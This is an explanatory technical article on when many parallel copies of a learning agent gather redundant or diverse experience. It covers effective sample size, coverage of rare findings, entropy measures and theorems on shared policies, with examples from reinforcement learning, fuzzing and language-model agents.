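# Redundant versus diverse experience in large populations of parallel learning agents

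## What does it mean for many copies of an agent to pool their experience?

In machine learning, an agent is a program that acts, observes the outcome, and adjusts to do better next time. Because an agent is software, its operator can run a thousand copies at once and let each copy learn from what all of them encounter. Engineers have long trained simulated robots and game-playing programs this way, and they have begun to let agents built on language models share what they find. *Pooled experience* means the records of all the copies' situations, actions and outcomes, used to improve every copy.

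The pool grows in proportion to the number of copies, but how much a learner can gain from it may not. If the copies face similar situations and act alike, much of each copy's experience repeats the others'. This repeated part is called *redundancy*, and when it is large, a thousand copies may learn little more than a few would.

Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of a coding agent, and each copy meets a program that fails to build. A *copy*, or instance, is one running agent among many that start from the same trained model or policy. Its *state* is the information in front of it at a given moment, such as the source files, the error message and the results of earlier commands. Its *actions* are what it can do next, such as editing a file or installing an older version of a library. The *policy* is the rule, usually partly random, by which the agent chooses an action in each state.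 A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, from the first error message to the end. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, such as 1 if the program builds and 0 if it doesn't.

Reinforcement learning methods adjust a policy to raise its expected total reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the tradeoff they all face between taking an action the agent already rates highly and taking a less familiar one that may be informative, which is called *exploration*. A copy that always reinstalls the library will never find out that a compiler flag would have fixed the build in a second. Under a simple rule called ε-greedy, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes its current favourite. With ε at 0.1 and two possible fixes, each copy applies the favourite 95% of the time, so about 950 of the thousand copies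 apply one fix and 50 apply the other, even though they all follow the same policy. *Behavioural diversity* means differences in how copies act in the same situation beyond this chance variation within one policy.

When a copy finishes, it can write down what it learned where the others will see it. In *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, a proposal from Mozilla.ai, Wilson (2026) complains that agents everywhere rediscover the same failures independently. The proposal sketches a shared store of short lessons, which other agents can confirm or flag as wrong. One sample entry warns that a certain service reports success while returning an error. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) goes further and stores whole trajectories, which any agent in the population can retrieve. Both designs improve what the copies can read without changing their underlying model, whereas the older way of pooling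 experience changes the policy itself.

### One learner, many environments

In parallel reinforcement learning, the copies usually act in separate replicas of one environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot arm. Each copy runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, called a rollout. The system gathers the records from all copies into a batch, a single learner uses it to update the policy, and every copy receives the new version. This cycle of acting, sharing and updating is a *round*. The batch size is the number of environments times the rollout length, so 8 environments and 128 steps make 1,024 records (Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*). Simulators running on graphics processors now allow thousands of environments on one device.

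Copies that work in rounds cannot learn from each other's results until the round ends. A thousand copies in a single round make all their attempts with the same knowledge, whereas a lone agent that makes a thousand attempts in sequence can change its approach after each one.

It also matters whose behaviour produced the data. *On-policy* data come from the policy that the learner is improving, and *off-policy* data come from a different one, such as an older version of the policy, another agent or a human demonstrator. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the most widely used on-policy method, makes a few updates on each batch and then discards it. In *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026) describe this as the main weakness of on-policy methods and stable training as their strength. Off-policy methods keep old records and learn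 from them repeatedly, which saves data but tends to require more tuning. Montenegro and colleagues concede that the distinction is blurry, since PPO's policy changes slightly during its updates on each batch. While every copy in a population runs the current policy, the whole pool is on-policy. Once the copies follow different policies, each copy's records are off-policy for the others, and the learner needs a method that can use off-policy data. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists the ability to learn from other agents' experience among the advantages of off-policy methods.

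### Where the repetition comes from

Copies can repeat one another because they meet the same situations, act the same way in them, or draw the same conclusions from the results. Each cause needs a different remedy, and making the copies behave differently fully fixes only the second.

Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when all the copies are at the same stage of a task. In the standard setup, all the environments start an episode together. If an episode lasts 100 steps and a rollout lasts 10, the first batch contains only steps 0 to 9 from every copy, the next only steps 10 to 19, and so on until the cycle repeats. Each batch therefore covers a narrow slice of the task, however many copies there are, and the learner tends to forget the early slices while it works on the later ones.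 Without changing the policy or the learning algorithm, they advanced each environment by a different number of steps before training began, so that every batch mixed early, middle and late moments. Training on difficult simulated robot tasks became faster and reached better final performance. In small test problems, the advantage grew with episode length, and a little natural randomness in where episodes began did not have the same effect.

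In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes a similar problem with 16 agents, all copies of the language model Claude. He had them write a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. Each copy claimed a task by writing a small lock file, and if the task was already taken, it had to choose another. This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. But when the copies moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which amounts to one giant task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes, so 16 copies were no better than one. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, handle a random majority of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler handle the rest, so that different copies ran into different bugs. Like the staggered starts, this varied what the copies encountered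 without changing how they worked.

Behavioural diversity directly addresses the redundancy that comes from copies taking the same action. If all thousand copies of the coding agent respond to the error by reinstalling the library, the pool contains the same experiment a thousand times, unless some of them try something else. Behaving differently also partly reduces the sameness of situations, because what an agent sees later depends on what it did earlier. A copy that downgraded the library, for example, now sees a new error message. Diversity can't change the first situation, which the environment or the operator sets.

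Sameness of conclusion is the hardest of the three to notice. Imagine that some copies retry the build, others edit the configuration, and all of them write in their notes that a server must be down, when the real cause is an expired security certificate. Their actions and records differed, but they all interpreted the evidence the same way. Acting differently helps only if some copy happens to take an action whose result rules out the shared interpretation. Otherwise, a different model or prompt could interpret the results, or the pool could keep the raw records so that someone can interpret them again. Wilson's proposal would require confirmations of an entry to come from varied sources, although mainly to guard against deliberate manipulation. In parallel reinforcement learning, the copies usually draw no conclusions of their own, since a single learner processes every record, and any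 misinterpretation is that learner's.

### What the experience is for

Whether repetition is a waste depends on what one wants from the data.

Some software tests fail on some runs and pass on others with no change to the code. To estimate how often such a test fails, someone has to run it many times. If the true rate is 30%, the typical error of an estimate from *n* independent runs is √(0.3 × 0.7 / *n*), which is 4.6 percentage points for 100 runs and 1.4 points for 1,000. A thousand copies doing exactly the same thing are therefore useful here, as long as their runs are independent. If they all use one overloaded server in the same minute, they give less information than a thousand independent runs would. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise estimate. Much of parallel reinforcement learning is estimation of this kind, because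 the learner has to work out from noisy outcomes which way to adjust the policy. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives steadier updates from less correlated data as the reason for running environments in parallel.

Discovery, by contrast, depends on *coverage*, the share of relevant situations and actions that at least one copy has tried. Suppose that a single obscure compiler flag repairs the build, and that each copy independently tries it with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of *n* copies finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, at least one of a thousand copies finds the flag 63% of the time, so chance variation within one policy works quite well. If *p* is one in a million, that falls to 0.1%, and if the policy never chooses the flag, no number of copies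 will find it. Once one copy has tried reinstalling the library, other copies that do the same in the same situation add nothing to coverage.

A third use is voting, where several copies answer the same question and some procedure picks the final answer. If each copy is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 11 copies is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If the copies all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, however many vote. So repeated attempts help with voting, as they do with estimation, but only if the errors differ. Voting also does nothing to prevent duplicate work. Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Share*, point out that parallel teams of language-model agents repeat one another's web searches and code even when combining their final answers makes the outcome more reliable.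 They gave the teams a common memory, along with a small trained model that decides which intermediate results are worth storing. Running time fell, and accuracy held steady or improved on the two benchmarks they used, even though teams that read one another's intermediate results cast less independent votes.

### Faster data and richer data

A thousand copies running one policy collect data a thousand times as fast as one copy, but the learner doesn't necessarily learn more from each record. *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents* (De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues, 2025), which studies agents that explore without any reward, describes the main benefit of identical policies as "computational speedup rather than sample complexity reduction". The learner needs as many samples as before but gets them sooner. The paper examines whether agents that specialise can do better, so that *N* of them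 provide more than *N* times the benefit of one.

The two gains are not entirely separate, though. Mayor and colleagues compared 8 environments running for 128 steps with 128 environments running for 8 steps on ten Atari games, so both batches held 1,024 records. The 128 environments scored higher and reached more of the state space. Tao and colleagues likewise saw generally better results in a maze task with 256 environments than with 64, at the same total number of steps. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) reports higher rewards in most cases from adding environments than from lengthening rollouts to reach the same batch size. This is probably because consecutive moments of one game resemble each other more than moments from separate games do. Separate starting points and ordinary randomness were enough to make each record more useful, even though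 the copies all ran the same policy.

Researchers disagree over whether a designer must deliberately make the copies differ, or whether chance, in the environment and in the copies' own choices, already spreads them widely enough. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an early demonstration of parallel training, observes that parallel learners are likely to be exploring different parts of the environment anyway, and that giving each its own exploration policy can widen the differences. In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018) list diversity among the properties that efficient joint exploration must have, because agents that share all their data and follow the same deterministic rule will all take the same path and leave the others untried. In *One Policy is Enough*, Cisneros-Velarde, Lyu and colleagues (2022)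 argue that such diversity isn't always required, proving that for a certain class of problems a single shared policy speeds up learning almost in proportion to the number of agents.

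## How can one measure how much new information the copies gather?

No single number measures how much new information the copies gather. The effective sample size, the usual measure for averages, can give a badly wrong estimate of the chance of finding something rare, so that chance has to be calculated separately. Two other measures cover how much the copies have learned about a particular question and how widely they have spread over the possible situations.

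### Estimating an average

Take the software test that fails 30% of the time, and let *N* copies each run it once, recording 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Each outcome has the same variance σ² (here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21). Suppose also that every pair of outcomes has the same correlation *r*, because all the copies use one server. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all the pairs. There are *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs with covariance *r*σ², so

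Var(sum) = Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²

The mean is the sum divided by *N*, and dividing by *N* divides the variance by *N*²:

Var(mean) = (σ² / N) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

The mean of *n* independent runs has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *n* gives

effective sample size = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Faes, Molenberghs and colleagues (2009) derive this formula for clustered data, such as patients within a trial, in *The Effective Sample Size and an Alternative Small-Sample Degrees-of-Freedom Method*. They show that it also holds for yes-or-no outcomes, because it depends only on variances and correlations. The same idea applies to any estimate of an average. *Effective Sample Size* (2014) explains that one compares the variance of the estimate with that of a single observation, and that the result need not be a whole number.

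For 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.05, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95, and the effective sample size is about 20. The typical error of the estimated failure rate is then 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 1,000 independent runs. As *N* grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/*r*, which is 20 here, so going from a thousand copies to a million adds as much information as less than half an independent run.

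A correlation this small matters so much because every copy shares it. It would arise, for example, if the server's load moved the true failure rate up or down by about 10 points from one minute to the next. A thousand runs in one minute measure that minute's rate very accurately, but they don't show whether the rate was unusually high or low. Spreading the runs out over time reduces this problem. If the same thousand copies run in 50 groups of 20 at well-separated times, each group gives as much information as 20 / 1.95, or about 10, independent runs, and the whole set gives as much as about 513.

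Faes and colleagues give a medical example of the same effect. Two trials of ovarian cancer treatment had 793 patients between them, and the correlation between patients in the same trial was only 0.038. For estimating average survival, the 793 patients provided as much information as about 49 independent patients. Neither trial could have provided more information than about 26 independent patients, however many it enrolled.

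The ceiling depends on every pair having the same correlation. If the correlation fades with distance, as it often does between successive moments of one trajectory, there is no ceiling. For example, 100 observations are worth about 34 independent ones if the correlation is 0.5 between neighbours, 0.25 between observations two steps apart and so on, but just under 2 if it is 0.5 between every pair.

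Shared disturbances can even help when the aim is to compare two things. Suppose each copy tests both the old and the new version of a library on the same server in the same minute. Whatever slows the server affects both results and largely cancels out of the difference. In Faes and colleagues' formula for before-and-after comparisons, a correlation of 0.5 makes 100 pairs of measurements worth 400 independent measurements rather than 200. (The importance-sampling effective sample size, despite its name, is a different quantity: the number of a learner's own samples that another policy's reweighted samples are worth.)

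Researchers have applied the formula to panels of language models that grade text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and treated the majority of 100 human answers as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

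An average correlation can also hide a more complicated pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, which makes them worth 3.51 independent judges. A calculation using the whole table of pairwise correlations gave 6.74 for the same ten, a sign that their errors did not all come from one common source.

### Finding something rare

Suppose a program accepts 1,000 kinds of input, exactly one of which crashes it, and each of 1,000 copies tests one kind at random, so each has a 0.1% chance of finding the crash. If the copies all make the same random choice, the chance that any of them finds it is still 0.1%. If they choose independently, the chance is 63%, as with the obscure compiler flag. If they instead divide the kinds among them, one copy is certain to find the crash, provided that somebody can list the kinds and that the crash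 happens every time.

The correlation between copies is not enough to predict the chance that at least one of them finds something. Suppose two populations of 1,000 copies are each testing a server for a crash. In the first, a scheduling error gives every copy the same input in 5% of rounds, and the copies choose inputs independently in the rest. In the second, the crash can happen only when the server is running an old library, which is the case in 2% of rounds, and each copy then has an independent 5% chance of triggering it. In both populations, a single copy finds the crash about once in 1,000 tries, and the correlation between any two copies' results is about 0.05, so the effective sample size is about 20. Yet at least one copy finds the crash in 60% of rounds in the first population and in only 2% in the second.

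The earlier formula for the chance of at least one find, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ for *N* independent copies, also gives the number of different situations that they can expect to meet. If one run meets situation *i* with probability pᵢ, adding up that chance over all the situations gives

expected number of distinct situations = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ]

With 1,000 equally likely kinds of input, 1,000 independent runs cover about 632 of them and leave the other 368 untested.

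Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, use this sum to explain a pattern in fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to find faults. Doubling the machines halves the time it takes to find the same faults again, but each additional fault within a fixed time needs exponentially more machines. For example, if one fault turns up in 1 run of 10, another in 1 of 100, another in 1 of 1,000 and so on, each tenfold increase in runs adds roughly one fault. They saw this pattern across almost 300 programs, but they did not run large fleets of machines. Instead, they divided the times recorded in ordinary campaigns by the number of imagined machines, which assumes that machines share their finds instantly and without overhead.

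*UltraFuzz* (2020) describes a system in which each fuzzing instance requests a new task when it finishes the last one. The speedup was more than proportional to the number of instances, even with the overhead of synchronisation, and *UltraFuzz* presents this as a possible threat to Böhme and Falk's law. But the law describes machines that together do no better than the sum of their separate efforts. A good division of tasks can do better than that sum by removing duplicate work from those efforts, though it does not make a very rare fault any easier to trigger.

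When a language model attempts one problem repeatedly, its chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, that chance often shrinks much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the slower decline to a tail of problems that the model almost never solves. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives it by averaging 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over problems of different difficulty, where *p* is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt and *k* is the number of attempts. The average success rate of one attempt is therefore a poor guide to how much repeated attempts will add. A model with a 50% chance on every problem solves 99.9% of them within ten attempts, but a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest stays at 50% however many attempts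 it makes.

In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an agent tried to reproduce 100 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. One run reproduced 56, and two runs together reproduced 63. A third attempt at the remaining cases added one more, and further attempts added none.

The repeats in *The History Is the Detector* (2026) were much more productive, at least by count. A language model judged the same 8,115 suspicious places in Pillow, an image-processing library, ten times with identical settings. The totals were similar, at 125 to 147 faults per run, but the runs often reported different places. Together they reported 243 different places, of which only 56 appeared in every run. On average, a second run added 32 places, a third added 18, and a tenth added between five and six. Part of the contrast with the kernel experiment may lie in what counted as a find. A reproduced vulnerability has to work,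 whereas the Pillow figures count the model's reports before any test at runtime, and random false alarms steadily add new findings.

An operator can estimate how much the next run will add from what earlier runs have found. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme borrowed a method from ecologists, who use the species they have seen only once to infer how many they have yet to see. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next sample is something new is the number of things seen exactly once divided by the number of samples. After 12 hours of fuzzing an image library, 447 program paths had come up exactly once among 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated chance that the next input would reach a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate was below 1 in a million.

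The same reasoning applies to the Pillow scans. Of the 243 places, 55 appeared in only one run, so an eleventh run should add about 55 / 10, or 5.5, new places. A related estimator gives a total of about 302 places that this scanner could report, however many times it is run. The number of real faults in Pillow could be higher or lower.

### Learning about a question

Counting discoveries treats each one as equally valuable. When the copies are trying to answer a particular question, information theory offers a finer measure. Suppose a failed build has eight equally likely causes. Identifying the right one takes three yes-or-no answers, so the uncertainty is 3 bits. If one copy runs an experiment that rules out four causes, that experiment supplies 1 bit. If another copy runs the same experiment and gets the same result, it supplies no new information. If it instead runs a different experiment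 that rules out two of the remaining four causes, it supplies another bit.

The chain rule for information puts this in general form. Write *Y* for the true cause and Z₁, Z₂ and so on for the copies' records. Then

I(Z₁, …, Z_N ; Y) = I(Z₁ ; Y) + I(Z₂ ; Y | Z₁) + … + I(Z_N ; Y | Z₁, …, Z_N₋₁)

Each term is the number of bits that one copy's record adds about *Y* beyond what all the earlier records supply. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to groups of language-model agents. They also define an effective channel count, which estimates the number of non-redundant sources in a group's outputs. They point out that the total number of bits cannot exceed the uncertainty in the question itself, which is 3 bits in the example. Unlike the ceiling of 1/*r*, this limit applies even to copies that never repeat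 one another.

The credit each copy receives depends on its place in the list. If two copies ran the same experiment, the one listed first gets the bit and the other gets zero, but the total is the same in either order. A copy with zero credit may therefore have done as much work as the one that got the bit.

Records can also provide more information together than they do separately. Suppose a build fails only when two libraries have different versions, and each library is equally likely to be old or new. One copy records the version of one library, and another copy records the version of the other. Neither record alone changes the odds that the versions match, so each provides 0 bits, but together they show whether the versions match. An operator who discarded every record that looked uninformative on its own would lose both.

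Computing these terms requires a definite question and the probabilities of its possible answers. An operator who sends copies to explore an unfamiliar system may have neither.

### Measuring how widely the copies spread

State entropy measures how evenly an agent's visits are spread over the possible states, and it can be computed without choosing a question for the data to answer. If an agent spends a share d(s) of its time in state *s*, its state entropy is −Σ d(s) log d(s). The entropy is zero if the agent never leaves one state and largest if it visits all states equally.

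For a population, one pools the visits of all the agents into a single distribution, the mixture. De Paola and colleagues split the entropy of the mixture into two parts:

pooled entropy = average entropy of each agent + average divergence of each agent from the mixture

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For agent *i*, it is the average of log(dᵢ(s) / d(s)) over the states the agent visits, where dᵢ(s) is the agent's share of time in state *s* and d(s) is the pool's share. It is zero when the agent's visits are distributed like the pool's, and it grows as the agent specialises.

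Suppose two agents can visit four states, A to D, and each agent divides its time equally among the states it visits. The parts, in bits, are as follows.

| Agent 1 visits | Agent 2 visits | Average entropy of each agent | Average divergence from the mixture | Pooled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B | B, C | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A, B | C, D | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | 2 | 0 | 2 |

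When one agent visits states A and B and the other visits C and D, each state has a share of 1/4 in the mixture and 1/2 for the agent that visits it. The ratio is 2 at every state, so the average divergence is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. In general, if *m* agents visit entirely separate states, each state's share in the mixture is 1/*m* of its share for the one agent that visits it. The ratio is then *m* at every state, and the average divergence is log *m*. This is the largest gain possible, about 10 bits for 1,000 agents, and it requires at least as many states as agents.

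Two agents that each roam over all four states reach the same pooled entropy as two that split the states between them, but the pair that splits them covers more states when visits are scarce. If each agent makes two visits at random, on average the roaming pair sees 2.7 different states and the other pair sees 3. Similarly, De Paola and colleagues prove a bound showing that an agent with a narrower range needs fewer samples before its record reflects its true distribution. Their training method therefore maximises the entropy of the states that the agents visit in a few episodes.

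### Novelty and noise

State entropy depends only on how often the agents visit each state, so a worthless state counts as much as an important one. If each coding agent's state includes a random session number, no two copies ever share a state, and 1,000 copies that did exactly the same thing get the full gain of log 1,000. Leaving the session number out of the state solves that case, but somebody has to decide which other differences don't matter. State entropy also doesn't count actions, so two copies that try different fixes for the same error add nothing to it unless the fixes lead to different states.

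When outcomes are noisy, repetition is worth more than these measures of novelty suggest. Suppose 1,000 copies each try a different compiler flag once. One flag always repairs the build, and with any of the others the build happens to pass 10% of the time. About 100 useless flags will look like successes, along with the real one. If the copies then run each of these 101 flags three more times, a useless flag passes all three with probability 1 in 1,000, so most likely only the real one is left. These 303 repeats add nothing to coverage, but without them the operator would still have 101 candidates. The whole search takes about 1,300 runs, compared with 4,000 for running every flag four times from the start.

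Recurrence across repeated runs is some evidence that a finding is real. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, ran five configurations of Claude five times each on ten small JavaScript applications. As the reference, they used the findings of a code scanner sold by their employer, Snyk. Of the 158 findings that matched the reference, 134 appeared in all five repetitions. Of the 161 that did not match, 80 appeared only once.

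But a finding can recur because every run makes the same mistake. In one application, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. The function only printed the query and returned an empty list, so there was nothing to attack. In another application, all 25 runs again reported an SQL injection that was missing from the reference, but this time Tal and colleagues judged it likely to be a real flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed. Because both findings appeared in all 25 runs, someone had to read the code to tell them apart.

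## Is it enough for every copy to follow the same policy?

A shared policy is enough for some problems. Copies that follow the same policy still collect different data if the environment or their choices are partly random. For one class of problems, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues proved that running such copies in parallel is almost as good as having a single agent make all the attempts in sequence. The guarantee requires enough rounds for the copies to learn from one another, though, and it stops improving once the copies far outnumber the rounds. In simulators, adding copies of one policy often helps a great deal, but starting every copy at the same point in the task can remove much of the benefit.

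### A proof that one policy can suffice

The theorem separates exploration from the use of its results. *P* agents explore replicas of one environment for *K* rounds, each playing one episode of *H* steps per round from the same starting state, without knowing what the reward will be. Afterwards a user supplies a reward, and a central server must compute a good policy for it from the pooled records alone. The quality of that policy shows how useful the agents' experience was.

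The environment must be a linear Markov decision process. In such a process, a known formula turns each state-action pair into a list of *d* numbers, called its features, and the reward and the probability of each next state are linear in those features. What the agents learn about one pair therefore carries over to other pairs with similar features. In the simplest case, nothing carries over and *d* is the number of state-action pairs.

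At the start of each round, the server adds up the features of every state and action that any agent has visited in a matrix Λ, one for each step of the episode. The matrix shows how much data the pool holds in each direction of the feature space. For an action with features φ, the server computes a bonus proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of similar visits. During exploration, this bonus replaces the reward. The server works backwards from the last step of the episode to estimate how much bonus each action can lead to, and all *P* agents then take the action with the highest estimate. This rule is deterministic, so only the environment can make the agents' trajectories differ.

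Leaving out constants and logarithms, the final policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

d^1.5 H³ / √(KP) + d² H³ / K

Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues call the two parts the base term and the overhead term. The base term is what a single agent would achieve after playing all *KP* episodes in sequence, and it accounts for the almost linear speed-up. The overhead term arises because the agents act simultaneously. Apart from a logarithm, it depends on the number of rounds, not the number of agents.

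The overhead arises because agents can't react to one another, and the server can't redirect them, until the round ends. If they all head for the region with the largest bonus, the thousandth visit adds much less than the first. The proof counts the rounds in which the data in some direction more than double, which means the bonuses guiding the agents were badly out of date. The data in any one direction can double only a limited number of times, so there are few such rounds, but each can waste the effort of all *P* agents. In an appendix, *One Policy is Enough* attributes these rounds to inefficient exploration across the agents and adds that more diverse exploration should make such sudden jumps less likely.

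A second theorem limits how much better agents with different policies could do. Even if every agent has its own policy, there are environments in which the agents have at least a one in ten chance of failing to find a policy within ε of the best, unless *KP* is at least a constant times (dH/ε)². In the worst case, then, the error can't fall faster than dH/√(KP). When *P* is at most of order *K*, the overhead term also falls at least as fast as 1/√(KP), and the shared policy reaches an error of d²H³/√(KP). Both errors depend on the number of agents and rounds in the same way, so diverse policies could reduce the error by at most a factor of dH².

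That factor can be large. When *d* and *H* are both 10, it is 1,000 in the error, which corresponds to a million times as many episodes because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes. The gap may come from loose proofs rather than real waste, and Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues ask whether coordinated exploration provably beats their simple method in some settings.

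### When the copies far outnumber the rounds

The ratio of the overhead term to the base term is about √(dP/K), again ignoring logarithms. The two terms are equal when *P* is *K*/*d*, and agents added beyond that point improve the guarantee little. The table shows the bound for *d* = 10, *H* = 10 and a million rounds, with all constants set to 1. The worst possible error is 10, because an agent can earn at most 1 per step.

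| Agents | Base term | Overhead term | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 million | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |

Increasing the number of agents from 100,000 to a billion uses ten thousand times as much experience and roughly halves the bound. Running 100,000 agents for a hundred times as many rounds would reduce it to 0.011.

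Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues argue that real systems stay on the safe side, with far fewer copies than rounds of training. Their example is the game-playing program AlphaZero, which trained on 700,000 batches of trajectories from only 5,000 parallel processors. The largest recent runs have more copies than rounds. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, ran one policy in 1,048,576 environments with rollouts of 256 steps. A trillion steps then take only about 3,700 rounds, so there were some 280 times as many copies as rounds. The comparison is rough, because PPO is not the algorithm in the theorem and a rollout is not a whole episode, but that run kept improving up to a trillion steps. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, and the error can keep falling after the bound stops improving,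 so the bound doesn't prove that identical copies are worse than diverse ones.

Such a proof exists for deterministic policies. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) considers cases where changing a policy is difficult but collecting data with it is easy, such as a recommendation system that must pass internal tests before every change. The paper allows a very large number of trajectories in each round and counts how many rounds an algorithm needs. An algorithm that must send out one deterministic policy per round needs on the order of *dH* rounds in the worst case. Roughly speaking, there are *dH* independent directions to explore, and a deterministic policy reaches only a fixed number of them in a round. An algorithm that may send out a mixture of deterministic policies needs only about *H* rounds, although the number of trajectories per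 round then depends on how easily the copies can reach every direction. With *d* = 100 and *H* = 10, using a mixture reduces the number of rounds from about 1,000 to about 10.

In a mixture, each copy draws one deterministic policy from a list at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. All the copies use the same list with the same odds, so they still share a single rule. The copies can share a rule as long as it is random enough to make them behave differently.

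It also matters when the randomness enters. Suppose that a copy reaches an unexplored room only by turning left at ten junctions in a row. If it tosses a coin at every junction, it gets there once in 1,024 attempts. If it chooses between "always left" and "always right" at the start, it gets there half the time. (Seed sampling, in which each copy keeps its own random seed, relies on the same kind of commitment.)

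The two papers are consistent, even though the shared policy in Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues' algorithm is deterministic. Their bound guarantees nothing until the number of rounds, *K*, exceeds about d²H², because before that the overhead term alone is larger than the worst possible error. For *d* = *H* = 10, that threshold is 10,000 rounds, far above the 100 or so below which a deterministic policy must sometimes fail.

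Adding more copies, even ones that follow a mixture of policies, can't fully replace the chance to adjust between rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that with *N* trajectories per round, any algorithm sometimes needs on the order of *H* divided by the base-*d* logarithm of *NH* rounds. An agent that doesn't yet know how to get past one stage of a task can't collect useful data about later stages. In the video game Breakout, for example, no copy sees a nearly empty wall until some policy can knock out most of the bricks. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows, under a different assumption about the environment, that the number of rounds must also grow with *d*, although only as fast as the logarithm of its logarithm.

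On the other hand, the copies needn't react very often. In *Communication Efficient Parallel Reinforcement Learning* (2021), *M* agents in identical but separate environments pool their data only when they have gathered enough new samples. The bound on their total regret, the reward lost by not having acted optimally from the start, grows with the square root of *M*. With a hundred times as many agents, the bound is ten times as large in total and a tenth as large per agent. Agents that take turns have the same bound, but their number of exchanges is proportional to the length of the run, while with pooling on demand it grows only with the logarithm of that length.

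In the extreme case, every copy follows a deterministic policy from the same starting state in a deterministic environment. All the trajectories are then identical, so a thousand of them have an effective sample size of 1. Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues' theorem also covers this case, because without noise there is nothing to average out. The copies lack only information about what they haven't tried, and they need further rounds to get it.

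### More environments or longer rollouts

Simulated games and robots usually fall somewhere between that extreme and full independence, and the number of environments is easy to vary. Mayor and colleagues found that 128 environments with 8-step rollouts beat 8 environments with 128-step rollouts, even though all the copies ran the same PPO policy. Each configuration ran for 100 million steps with five random seeds, so each of the 8 environments supplied 12.5 million consecutive steps, while each of the 128 supplied only about 780,000.

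Larger batches also helped, more so when they came from extra environments than from longer rollouts. The same tendency appeared in two games with procedurally generated levels and in three simulated robot tasks.

Another of their experiments varied the number of passes PPO makes over each batch, which is normally four. With eight passes, performance fell, as often happens when a network trains too long on the same data. Doubling the number of environments recovered the whole loss, so a larger and more varied batch could be reused more without hurting performance.

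It is harder to tell why the extra environments helped. At a fixed batch size, more environments mean shorter rollouts, which make the learner rely more on its own predictions of future reward and less on noisy outcomes. Mayor and colleagues also report that more environments raise the importance-sampling effective sample size. That measure falls when an update moves the policy away from the one that collected the data, so a high value indicates that updates changed the policy little and is weak evidence about whether the records repeat one another.

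Mayor and colleagues also found that adding environments barely improved the scores of a different learner, parallelised Q-network (PQN). PQN collects data from many environments in much the same way as PPO, but it learns to predict the total reward of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly. If more environments helped PPO only by making its data less repetitive, PQN should have gained as well. Mayor and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from what the two methods optimise. At the least, the value of richer data depends on the learning method.

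### Copies in lockstep

Synchronised episodes are a clearer case of waste, because Bharthulwar and colleagues removed it without changing the policy, the learner or the batch size. The records in each synchronised batch come from the same narrow slice of the task, which acts like the shared server in the flaky-test example. If differences between slices account for 5% of the variation in some quantity, a batch of any size estimates that quantity over the whole task no more precisely than 20 independent records would.

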